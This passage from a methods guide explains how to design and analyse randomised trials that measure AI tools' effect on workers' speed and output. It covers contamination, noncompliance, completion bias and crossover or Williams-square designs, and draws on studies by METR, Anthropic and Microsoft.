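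METR considered randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person would work either with AI or without it throughout. It expects this design to reduce selection bias among tasks, but to increase it among developers and lower statistical power. Developers who dislike giving up AI for half their tasks have more reason to refuse to take part if they might lose it for all of them.

The loss of power would be severe. Suppose each developer does 14 tasks, the within-person correlation is 0.6 and AI helps everyone equally. With N developers, the variance of the estimated effect is:

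randomising tasks: 2σ²(1 − 0.6)/(7N) ≈ 0.11σ²/N

randomising developers: 4σ²(0.6 + 0.4/14)/N ≈ 2.51σ²/N

METR would need roughly 1,250 developers instead of 57, about 22 times as many, to get the same precision, unless it could adjust for how fast each developer normally works.

Randomising developers can also reduce bias from task selection, but only if they list their tasks before learning which arm they are in. Otherwise, people in the AI arm might submit all ten tasks in the example, averaging 4 hours each, while people in the no-AI arm leave out the two largest and average 5 hours. The measured saving would then be 20% instead of 50%. When METR randomised tasks, developers chose which ones to submit before each was assigned to a condition, so the tasks in the two conditions were at least comparable.

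Giving everyone the same task prevents this. To reduce refusals, METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. Researchers can also recruit people who don't yet depend on AI, as Anthropic did in a trial described below, but they then learn little about heavy users. Whatever the approach, researchers should count how many eligible people declined and ask them why.

### Assignment

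Even after random assignment, the groups can differ in something other than the condition under study. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft experiment with this flaw, in which 388 employees of the retailer Gap worked in 194 pairs. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the experiment did not compare AI with no AI, but a trial that does could easily have the same flaw.

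Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet by video call, discuss the plan and ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript. An AI model graded the plans out of 22. The pairs who worked freely averaged 15.6 points, and those who followed the set procedure averaged 10.7.

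However, all the pairs who worked freely did so in the morning, and all the others worked in the afternoon, so the effect of the procedure can't be separated from any difference between the two sessions. If AI saves 20 minutes on a task but everyone takes 15 minutes longer after lunch, a trial with the AI arm in the afternoon and the no-AI arm in the morning will measure a saving of 5 minutes.

Farach and colleagues argue that time of day can't explain the whole gap of 0.81 standard deviations, because research on daily rhythms suggests that performance varies by at most about 0.3. That would still leave a gap of about 3 points. They acknowledge that this argument covers participants' tiredness but not an overloaded network or a tired facilitator. Of 62 afternoon pairs that described how they had worked, 23 never managed to meet. The procedure may have caused this by requiring a call, or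 the connection may have been worse that afternoon. There is no way to tell which, because nobody tried the procedure in the morning.

Adding pairs would not have helped, because the experiment would still have compared one morning with one afternoon. The researchers could have run both conditions in each session, in separate rooms. If a session can hold only one condition, a researcher can run 12 sessions, randomly assign six to each condition, and analyse the results with a sample size of 12 sessions rather than the number of participants.

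The arms should also run over the same weeks, because AI tools change. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance. They sorted the difficulties the experts described into nine groups and judged only one, that the tool may change during the study, to be specific to language models. Using one version of the model throughout avoids this. If that is impossible, running both arms at the same time at least exposes them to the same events, though the estimate will average over several versions of the tool.

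Baseline measurements have to be taken before assignment. Farach and colleagues first asked participants about their attitudes to AI after the writing task. By then, the pairs who had struggled with the set procedure had views 0.34 standard deviations less favourable than the other pairs. Their views improved more than the other pairs' did over the next exercise, in which they learned to treat AI as a "thought partner". But this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the lower starting point, and they concluded that people had probably just recovered from a frustrating first task.

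*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' AI experience and task skill before assignment and stratifying on both. It also recommends reporting who carried out the randomisation, what software they used, and how upcoming assignments were concealed. Concealment matters because a recruiter who knows the next place is in the no-AI arm might save it for someone less keen on AI. Apart from the AI, both arms should have the same screen layout and instructions, since extra training or a better editor in the AI arm would count as part of AI's effect.

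Participants will still know which group they are in. Those without AI may resent not having it and try less hard. Or they may work harder to prove they don't need it, which makes AI look less helpful. Logs of idle time can reveal large differences in effort. Equal pay and a promise of access to the tool after the trial may reduce resentment.

### Compliance

Contamination occurs when people assigned to work without AI use it. This is hard to prevent when the tools are free and familiar. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people with chemical or biological threats, describes three ways it happens: participants with ordinary internet access see AI-written text in search results, use commercial AI tools after hours, or share what they have learned with other participants they know. Researchers can detect much of this with screen recordings,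 browser extensions and activity logs. They should also decide whether an AI summary above the search results counts as AI, and block it if it does.

People in the AI arm can also fail to comply by ignoring the tool. Researchers then have to distinguish the effect of being assigned AI from the effect of using it. The effect of assignment, or intention-to-treat effect, is the difference between the arms when everyone is counted in the arm they were randomly assigned to. The effect of use is the difference that using AI makes for people who would use it if assigned to the AI arm but not otherwise.

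Suppose participants fall into three types, with these average times in minutes:

| Type | Share | In the no-AI arm | In the AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in either arm | 20% | 60 | 60 |
| Use AI only if assigned it | 70% | 100 | 80 |
| Use AI in neither arm | 10% | 130 | 130 |
| Everyone | 100% | 95 | 81 |

The effect of being assigned AI is −14 minutes. It comes entirely from the 70% whose behaviour depends on their arm, because everyone else works the same way in both. The researcher can't identify these people individually, but can calculate their share. AI use is 90% in the AI arm and 20% in the no-AI arm, a difference of 70 percentage points. Therefore:

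effect of using AI = −14/0.70 = −20 minutes

Dropping everyone who didn't comply would overstate the time AI saves. It would leave the 90% of the AI arm who used AI, with an average of about 76 minutes, and the 80% of the no-AI arm who did not, with an average of about 104, for an apparent saving of 28 minutes. This overstatement occurs because the slow people who never use AI are removed from the AI arm, and the fast people who always use it are removed from the no-AI arm.

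The division is valid only under certain assumptions. People must have been assigned to the arms at random, and assignment must affect times only by changing whether people use AI, not by discouraging or training them. There must be nobody who would use AI if assigned to the no-AI arm but not if assigned to the AI arm. One person's AI use must not change another's time, as it would if colleagues shared AI-written code. Even then, the 20 minutes applies only to people whose AI use depends on their arm, not to those who would always or never use it.

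Contamination also reduces precision. If the groups' rates of AI use differ by 70 percentage points, the effect of assignment shrinks to 0.7 times the effect of use, and detecting it takes about twice as many people (1/0.7²). The trial in the earlier example would need 463 participants instead of 227.

The guidelines recommend the effect of assignment as the main result, with the effect of use as a secondary check. A company deciding whether to offer a tool needs the effect of assignment, provided its staff would use the tool about as much as the participants did. But if half the no-AI group secretly used AI, the effect of assignment would greatly understate what the company would lose by banning AI.

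### Free access for 400 social scientists

In a trial reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the difference in use between the groups was far smaller. Anthropic recruited quantitative social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code, its coding agent. Another 560 formed the control group, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026). The control group received nothing but could use any AI they liked.

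| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

The share of surveyed social scientists who regularly used coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. Faisal reports that 14% of the control group paid for the subscription that includes Claude Code, compared with 31% of the researchers who had received it free. The trial therefore compared researchers who had an extra push towards coding agents with researchers who did not have that push.

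After six months, being assigned free access had increased the number of empirical projects researchers started by 14%. Dividing this by the 7-percentage-point difference between the groups in use of AI for analysis gives a 200% effect from using AI. That would mean the people who took up AI because of the offer started extra projects equal to twice the control group's average, which is hard to believe.

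The division fails because whether people used AI for analysis is a poor measure of what the offer changed. Claude Code could have helped with other parts of a project. Someone in the control group who asked a chatbot one question about a regression also counts as a user, the same as someone who had an agent write the whole analysis, so the offer could have changed how people worked without changing their answer to the survey question. A count of hours or tasks done with an agent would have been more useful than a yes or no.

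The small difference in use also limits what the trial's other main result can show. Faisal reports that researchers with free access submitted or posted 3.5% more papers, with a confidence interval from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more. The 248 researchers who had adopted coding agents before the trial posted 27% more papers than those who had not. These early adopters chose AI for themselves and may have been more productive anyway, so 27% probably overstates the effect of AI. But the 3.5% estimate reflects a small difference in use, over a period in which few new projects could become papers, so it does not show that regular use of a coding agent has little effect.

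### Completion

If AI changes who finishes a task, as it did for product managers in the Figma trial, the finishers in the two arms are different kinds of people. Suppose AI cuts everyone's time by 25%, each arm has five evenly matched developers, and the session ends after 100 minutes:

| | Time needed to finish (minutes) | Finished | Mean of finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI arm | 40, 60, 80, 120, 160 | 3 of 5 | 60 |
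| AI arm | 30, 45, 60, 90, 120 | 4 of 5 | 56 |

Among developers who finished, AI appears to reduce task time by only 6%, because it enabled the fourth developer to finish, and that developer's 90 minutes raised the AI group's average.

A simple remedy is to compare medians. Both unfinished tasks in the no-AI arm took more than 100 minutes, so the median is 80 minutes regardless of exactly how long they took. The median in the AI arm is 60 minutes, which gives the correct saving of 25%. This works as long as more than half of the tasks in each arm are finished.

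Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, keeps unfinished tasks in the data and records them as taking at least 100 minutes. One version compares the average time worked up to the limit, which is 76 minutes without AI and 65 with it, a saving of 14%. That figure is right for a team that stops work after 100 minutes, but it leaves out time saved beyond the limit. Another version, the accelerated failure time model, assumes that AI multiplies everyone's time by the same factor and estimates that factor from finished and unfinished tasks together. With enough people, it would recover the 25%, provided the model describes the spread of times correctly.

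These methods suit a time limit because it stops everyone at the same point. They work less well when people quit, because standard survival analysis treats someone who quits after 30 minutes as if they would have gone on to finish at the same rate as those still working then. People usually quit because they are stuck, so this makes the group with more quitters look faster than it is. Counting a quitter as not having finished within 100 minutes is safer because it is true whatever the reason for quitting.

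If the researcher doesn't know what happened to the missing people, bounds can show how much they might affect the result. Lee bounds assume that AI may help people finish but never prevents them from finishing. Under this assumption, everyone who finished without AI would also have finished with it, and the AI arm includes extra finishers who would not have finished without AI. In the example, 80% finish with AI and 60% without, so a quarter of the finishers in the AI arm are extra.

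The researcher doesn't know which developer to remove from the AI arm, so tries both extremes. Removing the slowest leaves times of 30, 45 and 60 minutes, an average of 45. Removing the fastest leaves 45, 60 and 90, an average of 65. The no-AI arm averages 60 minutes, so the effect on developers who would finish with or without AI is between 15 minutes saved and 5 minutes lost. The true effect on those three developers is 15 minutes saved, at one end of the range. The range is wide because completion differs so much between the arms.

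In the Microsoft experiment, 4 of the 97 pairs who worked freely produced no document, compared with 26 of the 97 who had to follow the procedure. Farach and colleagues therefore trimmed about 24% of the documents from the first group. The estimated effect of the procedure was −5.0 points, with bounds of −7.0 and −3.3. Missing documents alone are therefore unlikely to explain the lower scores, although the bounds don't account for the difference between morning and afternoon. The researchers also analysed failure to produce a document as a separate outcome. Losing a quarter of the documents could matter more to an employer than a drop in the quality of the rest.

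METR had the same problem with tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. If they abandoned the longest of these tasks, AI looked less helpful than it was. One developer finished none of their no-AI tasks, so their times with and without AI can't be compared. Recording the hours spent on abandoned tasks would at least allow a survival analysis.

Finished tasks can also differ in quality. Some of METR's developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they added, depended on whether they had AI. Suppose a developer would take 100 minutes to write a feature without AI. With AI, they would take 80 minutes to write it and another 20 to write tests they would otherwise have skipped. The total times are equal even though the developer does more with AI. Giving both arms the same fixed requirements reduces the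 problem, and graders who don't know which arm the code came from can check for remaining differences in quality.

Similar dropout in the two arms is reassuring but does not prove that the same kinds of people left. Faisal reports that in Anthropic's trial, 82% of the researchers with free access and 79% of the controls answered the final survey. Under Lee's assumption, a researcher would have to trim less than 4% of one group. But if the offer of free access kept enthusiasts in the study and drove away people who disliked the tool, Lee's assumption would be wrong, and the groups could differ despite their similar response rates.

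### Timing

When developers use agents, some may report clock time and others only active time. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes without AI, and with an agent takes 60 minutes of clock time but only 20 of active time. AI then appears to increase task time by 20% or reduce it by 60%, depending on which time the developer reports. Developers in the no-AI group don't have this choice, so the error affects only the AI group and doesn't cancel out when the groups are compared.

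Overlapping work causes another problem when the researcher randomises tasks. While the agent works on one task, the developer might work on a no-AI task in the same study. If the agent's messages interrupt the no-AI task and make it take longer, AI will look better because it slowed down the unaided work.

METR found the reported times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, though it considered this less serious than the missing people and tasks. A researcher can require participants to work on one task at a time, but this removes part of the benefit of agents, being able to do other things while they run. Alternatively, participants can press a button whenever they switch tasks, so the researcher can report active time and clock time separately.

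Another approach is to fix the time and measure what people achieve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a later pilot in which participants had eight hours of active time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

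This design avoids several of METR's earlier problems. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part, and nobody could hold back tasks because everyone had the same one. But the design compares a newer model with an older one, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. One optimisation task also may not represent a developer's ordinary work.

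### Rules to set in advance

Once researchers have seen the results, they can find plausible reasons to exclude a slow participant or redefine AI use. The guidelines therefore ask them to publish their rules before collecting data, name a single primary outcome and explain any later changes. For a trial of a coding assistant, the rules might be:

| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Population | Professional Java developers who have used an AI assistant in the past month |
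| Primary outcome | Active minutes until the code passes the required tests |
| Time limit | 180 minutes; anyone who stops earlier counts as unfinished at 180 |
| Contamination | Any prompt to an AI tool by someone in the no-AI arm, according to screen recordings |
| Main analysis | Everyone stays in the arm that chance gave them |
| Reason to pause | Completion rates in the arms differ by more than 15 points after 60 people |

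The last rule lets researchers fix a fault, such as a broken login in one arm, before it ruins the trial. Completion is also an outcome that AI may affect, so a gap in completion rates between the arms is a reason to look for faults, not to stop a trial that is working properly.

The guidelines also call for a diagram showing how many people in each arm joined, finished and were included in the analysis, and they include a template for the main claim. For example, a completed version might read: "Among professional Java developers, assignment to an AI assistant reduced active time by 20% (95% interval: 6% to 32%), compared with ordinary web search, in a three-hour session." A researcher who can't fill in the comparison or the population has probably claimed too much. Nobody has tested whether following all 33 guidelines makes trials more reliable, and small teams may struggle to follow them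 all.

The Microsoft experiment shows why researchers should choose the outcome before the trial. The researchers did not preregister it. In the second exercise, where people wrote alone after one of two kinds of training, 68% of the documents received the maximum score, and average scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.22). The researchers then compared the share of perfect scores and found 77% with the "thought partner" training and 62% with standard training (p = 0.02). They say they chose this comparison after seeing how many scores were at the maximum. The result is also fragile, because 55% of the thought partner group and 37% of the standard group submitted nothing, and the Lee bounds run from 10 percentage points fewer perfect scores to 31 points more. A pilot would have shown that the grading gave too many documents the maximum score, and the researchers could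 have changed it before the trial began.

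## Designs that keep some within-person evidence

Researchers who distrust the second half of a crossover can still observe each person more than once. The designs below range from one in which half the participants never work with AI to ones in which everyone changes condition several times. The examples again assume that developers need 100 minutes for a task without AI and 80 with it, that log times have a standard deviation of 0.6, and that one person's times on two tasks have a correlation of 0.6.

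### A baseline task before assignment

In this design, everyone first does a task without AI. The researcher then randomly assigns half of them to do a second task with AI and the other half to do it without. The main analysis compares the two groups' second-task times, adjusting for each person's first-task time.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang used this design in a 2023 experiment with ChatGPT. They asked 453 professionals to do two writing tasks typical of their occupations, and gave half of them access to ChatGPT before the second. Access cut average time by 40% and raised quality scores by 18%. The model is now several generations old, so these figures are of historical interest. Becker and colleagues list the experiment among those in which AI helped weaker or less experienced workers most. A baseline task lets researchers look for this pattern, because it measures everyone's ability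 before anyone has AI.

As with resting heart rates, the researcher can either subtract each person's first-task time from their second-task time or adjust for it in a regression. The regression corrects for differences between people only to the extent that first-task times predict second-task times.

Suppose that by chance the AI arm averages 110 minutes on the baseline task and the no-AI arm averages 100. With a correlation of 0.6 and the same spread on both tasks, only 6 of those 10 minutes should reappear on the second task, because the other 4 were bad luck on the first. The AI arm then averages 86 minutes on the second task and the no-AI arm 100:

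| Method | Calculation | Estimated effect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the baseline | 86 − 100 | −14 |
| Subtract the baseline | (86 − 110) − (100 − 100) | −24 |
| Adjust for the baseline | (86 − 100) − 0.6 × (110 − 100) | −20 |

All three methods are right on average over many random assignments, but they need different numbers of people. To detect a 20% saving, a trial needs 182 people if the researcher subtracts the baseline and 145 if the researcher adjusts for it. If the correlation is only 0.25, subtracting would take about 340 people, more than the 227 needed without a baseline.

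The baseline must be measured before anyone has AI. Ho and Min warn researchers not to adjust second-task times in a crossover for first-task times, because the first condition has already affected them. In the running example without carryover, people who start with AI average 80 minutes on the first task and people who start without it average 100. Adjusting for first-task times would treat that gap as a difference in ability. With a regression slope of 0.6, the adjustment would raise the saving measured on the second task from 20 minutes to 32.

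A baseline task also gives people practice. Everyone gets the same practice before assignment, so it doesn't make the arms unequal, but it can change the effect of AI. Suppose the baseline task cuts the time needed for the next task from 100 minutes to 85 without AI, and from 80 to 78 with it. AI then saves 7 minutes instead of 20. The trial would correctly measure the effect on people who have just done a similar task, but a manager might want to know the effect on people who haven't.

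A researcher can check for this by giving the baseline task to a random subset of participants. The foreign-aid survey experiment described earlier did this. Some respondents gave their opinion before and after learning about the budget, others only afterwards, and the estimated effects differed. An easier precaution is to choose a baseline task that takes similar skills but teaches nothing useful for the main task, such as one in a different codebase.

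This design suits a trial meant mainly to estimate the average effect of AI, when people differ widely in speed and a short task can measure those differences. It doesn't show how much AI changed each person's time. Each person in the AI arm has one time without AI and one with it, but the gap between the two also reflects practice, any difference between the tasks, and luck.

### A crossover with the first period as the main result

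A researcher can run an ordinary crossover in which the main analysis compares the arms in the first period and a secondary analysis uses both periods. The researcher recruits as many people as a between-subjects trial would need, randomly assigns them to the two orders, and publishes the analysis plan before collecting data.

The main result is free of carryover, and the plan avoids the distortion of the two-stage carryover test because the researcher doesn't use the data to choose the analysis. The remaining assumption is that expecting to switch doesn't change how people do the first task. List suggests concealing each condition until it begins. In an AI trial, this could mean telling participants only that they will do two tasks with tools the researcher provides.

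With 227 people and a measured saving of 20%, the first period alone gives a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 32%. If an analysis of both periods also gave 20%, the interval would narrow to 14% to 25%, provided that carryover was equal in the two orders. Readers who doubt that assumption can still use the first-period interval. If the two analyses disagree, the first-period estimate remains the main result, and the researcher reports the disagreement without claiming to know its cause.

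The first period is much less useful in a small trial. Ho and Min suggest using Fisher's exact test here, which gives the probability that random assignment alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If 8 of 10 developers finish within an hour with AI and 3 of 10 without it, the p-value is 0.07, so even that large a gap would not count as statistically significant. Ho and Min add that small groups may differ in other ways, which the test doesn't correct.

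The second task adds cost without making the main result more precise. At the earlier prices of $100 per recruit and $150 per task, it raises the total cost for 227 people from $56,750 to $90,800. List points out this money is wasted if the researcher already knows that the second period won't be usable. The design makes more sense when people will join only if they are sure of getting AI at some point, or when recruiting them costs far more than a second task.

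### Four orders instead of two

Adding two groups that never switch turns a crossover into a design with four orders: AI–AI, AI–none, none–AI and none–none. Researchers can assign a quarter of the participants to each order at the start, or randomise everyone again just before the second task, a design that Ho and Min call sequential randomisation. Re-randomising produces the same four orders in roughly equal numbers, and participants can't know their second condition while doing the first task.

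The extra groups can distinguish explanations that look identical in a crossover. In the earlier example, second-task times of 70 minutes with AI and 96 without it could mean either that people who start with AI miss out on practice or that AI helps more on the second task. These explanations predict different times for the people who don't switch:

| Order | Second-task time if AI users practise less | Second-task time if AI helps more on the second task |
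|---|---|---|
| None–AI | 70 | 70 |
| AI–none | 96 | 96 |
| AI–AI | 76 | 70 |
| None–none | 90 | 96 |

Comparing people who had the same second condition but different first conditions estimates carryover. In the middle column, starting with AI adds 6 minutes to the second task, whether that task is unaided (96 − 90) or done with AI (76 − 70). In the last column, both differences are zero.

Comparing people with the same first condition but different second conditions estimates the effect of AI on the second task. In the middle column, the effect is −20 minutes both among people who started with AI (76 − 96) and among those who started without it (70 − 90). In the last column, both differences are −26 minutes.

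Ho and Min tested fresh randomisation in simulations where the first treatment changed a personal characteristic that affected the second outcome. The crossover design gave biased estimates unless the analysis correctly accounted for that characteristic. Fresh randomisation gave unbiased estimates under every analysis they tried, including one that adjusted for an irrelevant variable.

The price is precision, because half the participants never switch and so can't be compared with themselves. If earlier AI use changes the second task by the same amount whatever comes next, the variance of the estimated effect is:

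4σ²(1 − ρ²) / ((2 − ρ²)N)

With ρ = 0.6, this variance is about 1.56σ²/N, compared with 0.8σ²/N in a crossover and 4σ²/N between subjects. Detecting a 20% saving would take about 89 people, compared with 46 in a crossover and 227 between subjects.

Four orders also make carryover easier to measure. In the earlier trial with 40 developers and a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the standard error of the carryover estimate falls from 17 minutes to 8.4. Detecting 6 minutes of carryover with 80% power would take about 610 developers instead of 2,500. That is still far more than most trials can recruit, so the groups that don't switch are more useful for correcting the estimate than for proving that carryover is absent.

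The correction becomes harder if carryover depends on whether people use AI on the next task. Suppose people who used AI on the first task have learned to use it well, so the AI–AI group takes 66 minutes instead of 76. AI then saves 30 minutes for people who have just used it and 20 for people who haven't. A single carryover term in the regression would not capture this difference, and the researcher should report both effects. The researcher could estimate the effect on newcomers only from the first period, which again requires 227 people.

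Ho and Min also propose a selective version of fresh randomisation for trials where one condition, such as a sugar pill, has no lasting effect. Unaided work doesn't meet this requirement because people learn from it. They advise against both crossovers and designs with fresh randomisation unless recruitment is difficult.

### Many tasks per person

A researcher can also randomly assign individual tasks to be done with or without AI. If each participant works through many tasks in a random order, tasks with AI and tasks without it are equally likely to follow earlier AI use. Short-lived carryover therefore changes the times in both conditions by the same amount on average, as long as its effect doesn't depend on whether the next task uses AI. Effects that build up over weeks, such as a gradual loss of skill, don't cancel in this way.

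Becker and colleagues used this design in METR's early-2025 trial. The developers mostly worked in the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are long out of date, so the result is a poor guide to current tools.

The 16 developers worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and recorded their active time on each.

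AI increased their time by 19%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists forecast a 39% cut and machine learning researchers a 38% cut.

The forecasts also served as a baseline, and each took only a moment to write down. They had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, as good as the baseline task in the earlier example. Adjusting for them mattered because the tasks in the AI condition happened, by chance, to be slightly longer. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes of unaided work for those tasks and 106 for the others. The raw averages gave a 34% slowdown, and the adjusted estimate was 19%.

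Becker and colleagues also examined whether the slowdown occurred because developers were still learning to use Cursor, which only 44% had used before. Leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks of each developer hardly changed the estimate, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. However, a second developer later reported over 100 hours of experience before the trial, and including that developer's tasks would reduce the speedup among experienced users to roughly zero.

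The researchers also warn that a speedup among long-term users could come mostly from a decline in their unaided skill. Randomising tasks can't reveal this, because the same developer does the tasks in both conditions. Detecting the decline would require unaided times from before the developer began using AI, or a comparison group that didn't use it.

Task order is a weakness of the trial. Developers knew which tasks allowed AI and chose when to do each one. If they did the unaided tasks while fresh and left the AI tasks until they were tired, AI would look slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out because they couldn't see the developers' whole working day. A future trial could assign the tasks in a random order, or reveal the condition only when developers start a task.

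Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said tasks with AI felt like less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something about it, though they also mistakenly believed it saved time. The researchers didn't measure effort on each task, so they couldn't test this explanation. A short effort rating after every task would have let them compare each developer's ratings with and without AI.

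### More tasks or more people

The researchers estimated that AI slowed 75% of the developers. With the variation in task times assumed in the examples, about 80% would appear slower even if AI slowed everyone by exactly 19%, so the 75% figure is not evidence that AI helped the other quarter.

Sixteen people are also a thin basis for conclusions about other developers. The variance of the average effect has two parts:

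variance = (variance of true effects) / people + (variance from task noise) / people

Adding tasks per person shrinks only the second part. Suppose the true effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the log scale, and 16 developers do 16 tasks each, half of them with AI. The standard error is about 0.060. Ten times as many tasks per developer would lower it to 0.040, while ten times as many developers would lower it to 0.019. With 16 developers, it can't fall below 0.15/√16, or 0.0375, however many tasks they do.

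The right standard error depends on whether the researcher wants to know the effect of AI on these 16 developers or on developers like them. The researcher can treat the tasks as separate pieces of evidence when estimating the effect on these 16, as Becker and colleagues did in their main analysis. Estimating the effect on similar developers requires allowing for how the result might have differed with another 16. Becker and colleagues also repeatedly resampled developers and then tasks within developers, which gave a somewhat wider interval. Even this method assumes that the 16 are a random sample of the developers of interest, but they were volunteers.

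### Five people and twenty papers

In METR's trial, only one developer did each task, so the researchers never saw the same task done both with and without AI. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues solved this in a June 2026 trial, reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, by giving the same tasks to several people. The trial grew out of CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research by running its code. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science.

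Each person attempted ten papers, five with an AI agent and five without, in a random order fixed in advance. Two or three people attempted each paper, and at least one worked in each condition. Nobody did the same paper twice, so nobody could carry over its solution. This gave 50 sessions, which the researchers analysed with the model:

log time = effect of condition + effect of paper + effect of person + noise

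The paper term removes differences in difficulty, and the person term removes differences in general speed. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, so AI cut the time by about 53%. The true saving may have been larger, because 5 of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did.

The researchers grouped the sessions by person when calculating the standard error. After correcting for the small number of groups, they had the equivalent of 3.7 independent pieces of information for estimating uncertainty, not 50. The resulting 95% interval for the speedup is about 1.6 to 2.8 times. The speedup is clear for these five people, but all five were co-authors with master's degrees in data science. The researchers acknowledge that the participants may not represent other researchers and may have been influenced by their expectations.

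Session length also measures clock time, not the time the person spent working. In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent needed no help after the person started it. Nadgir and colleagues note that reproducing a result by hand teaches people about the code and data, a benefit that a comparison of times leaves out.

Randomising many tasks is the best choice for measuring how the effect varies between particular people or kinds of task. It suits work that comes in many separate pieces, but not a project where every task depends on the last. Participants must also accept working without AI for half their tasks, which was the main difficulty in METR's later study.

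### Balanced sequences for three or more conditions

A company might compare unaided work with two kinds of AI, such as a chatbot and an agent. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and four can be ordered in 24. A Latin square uses only as many orders as there are conditions, with each condition appearing once in each position. For three conditions, the orders could be ABC, BCA and CAB.

In those three orders, B always comes straight after A unless it comes first. If A makes people slower on the next task, B will suffer more than C. A Williams square also balances which condition comes immediately before which. Three conditions need all six orders, but four conditions need only four:

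```
Order 1:   A  B  D  C
Order 2:   B  C  A  D
Order 3:   C  D  B  A
Order 4:   D  A  C  B
```

Each letter appears once in every column, and each follows every other letter exactly once.

Hou, Lee and colleagues used a Williams square in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (September 2026), a study of AI tutors. They gave 131 adults three Python tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor answered any question and wrote code on request. Another only asked questions, unless the learner gave up or stayed stuck for too long. The third gave more help when a learner was stuck and less when the learner made progress. Between 20 and 25 people followed each of the six orders. Learners found the third tutor less frustrating than the one that only asked questions. The study had no condition without AI, but a trial comparing AI with unaided work could use the same orders.

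Balance alone doesn't remove carryover. Suppose tutor A adds 6 minutes to the next task. Tutors B and C each come right after A in two of the six orders, so their averages rise by 2 minutes. A never follows itself, so its average doesn't change, and it looks 2 minutes faster relative to B and C than it should. Adding a term for the preceding tutor to the analysis can correct this, and the Williams square lets the researcher estimate that term. The correction raises the sample needed to detect a 20% difference between two conditions from 46 people to about 57. Effects that last beyond the next task would need further terms.

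Hou and colleagues gave everyone the tasks in the same order. Each tutor appeared about equally often with each task, so the comparison of tutors is fair. But the third task was always the staffing roster, so the researchers can't tell whether people did better or worse on it because of practice or the task itself. To separate the two, they would have had to vary the order of the tasks as well as the tutors.

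Longer sequences also give people more chances to leave. Of the 162 people who began, 21 completed no task and nine completed only one or two. Another person met the same tutor three times, and the researchers analysed the remaining 131. If one tutor made people more likely to quit, an analysis of only those who finished would leave out part of its harm.

The table below shows how many people each design needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving, under the assumptions in the examples. For the design with many randomised tasks, we also assume that the true effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.15.

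| Design | Carryover | People needed | Evidence on individual effects | Burden on each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline task, then AI or no AI | Equal in both arms, but practice may change the effect of AI | 145 | Only averages for people who were fast or slow at baseline | Two tasks; half never get AI |
| Crossover with first period as main result | Cannot affect the main result | 227 | One noisy difference per person | Two tasks, one in each condition |
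| Four orders | Researcher can estimate it | 89 if it is the same whatever comes next, otherwise 227 | One noisy difference for half the people | Two tasks; a quarter never get AI |
| Many randomised tasks | Cancels if short-lived, unrelated to the next condition and tasks are in random order | About 12, with 16 tasks each | Strongest, but still rough with 16 tasks | Days or weeks of work, half of it without AI |
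| Williams square, three conditions | Researcher can estimate it from one task to the next | 57 for each pair of conditions | One noisy difference per pair of conditions | Three tasks, one in each condition |
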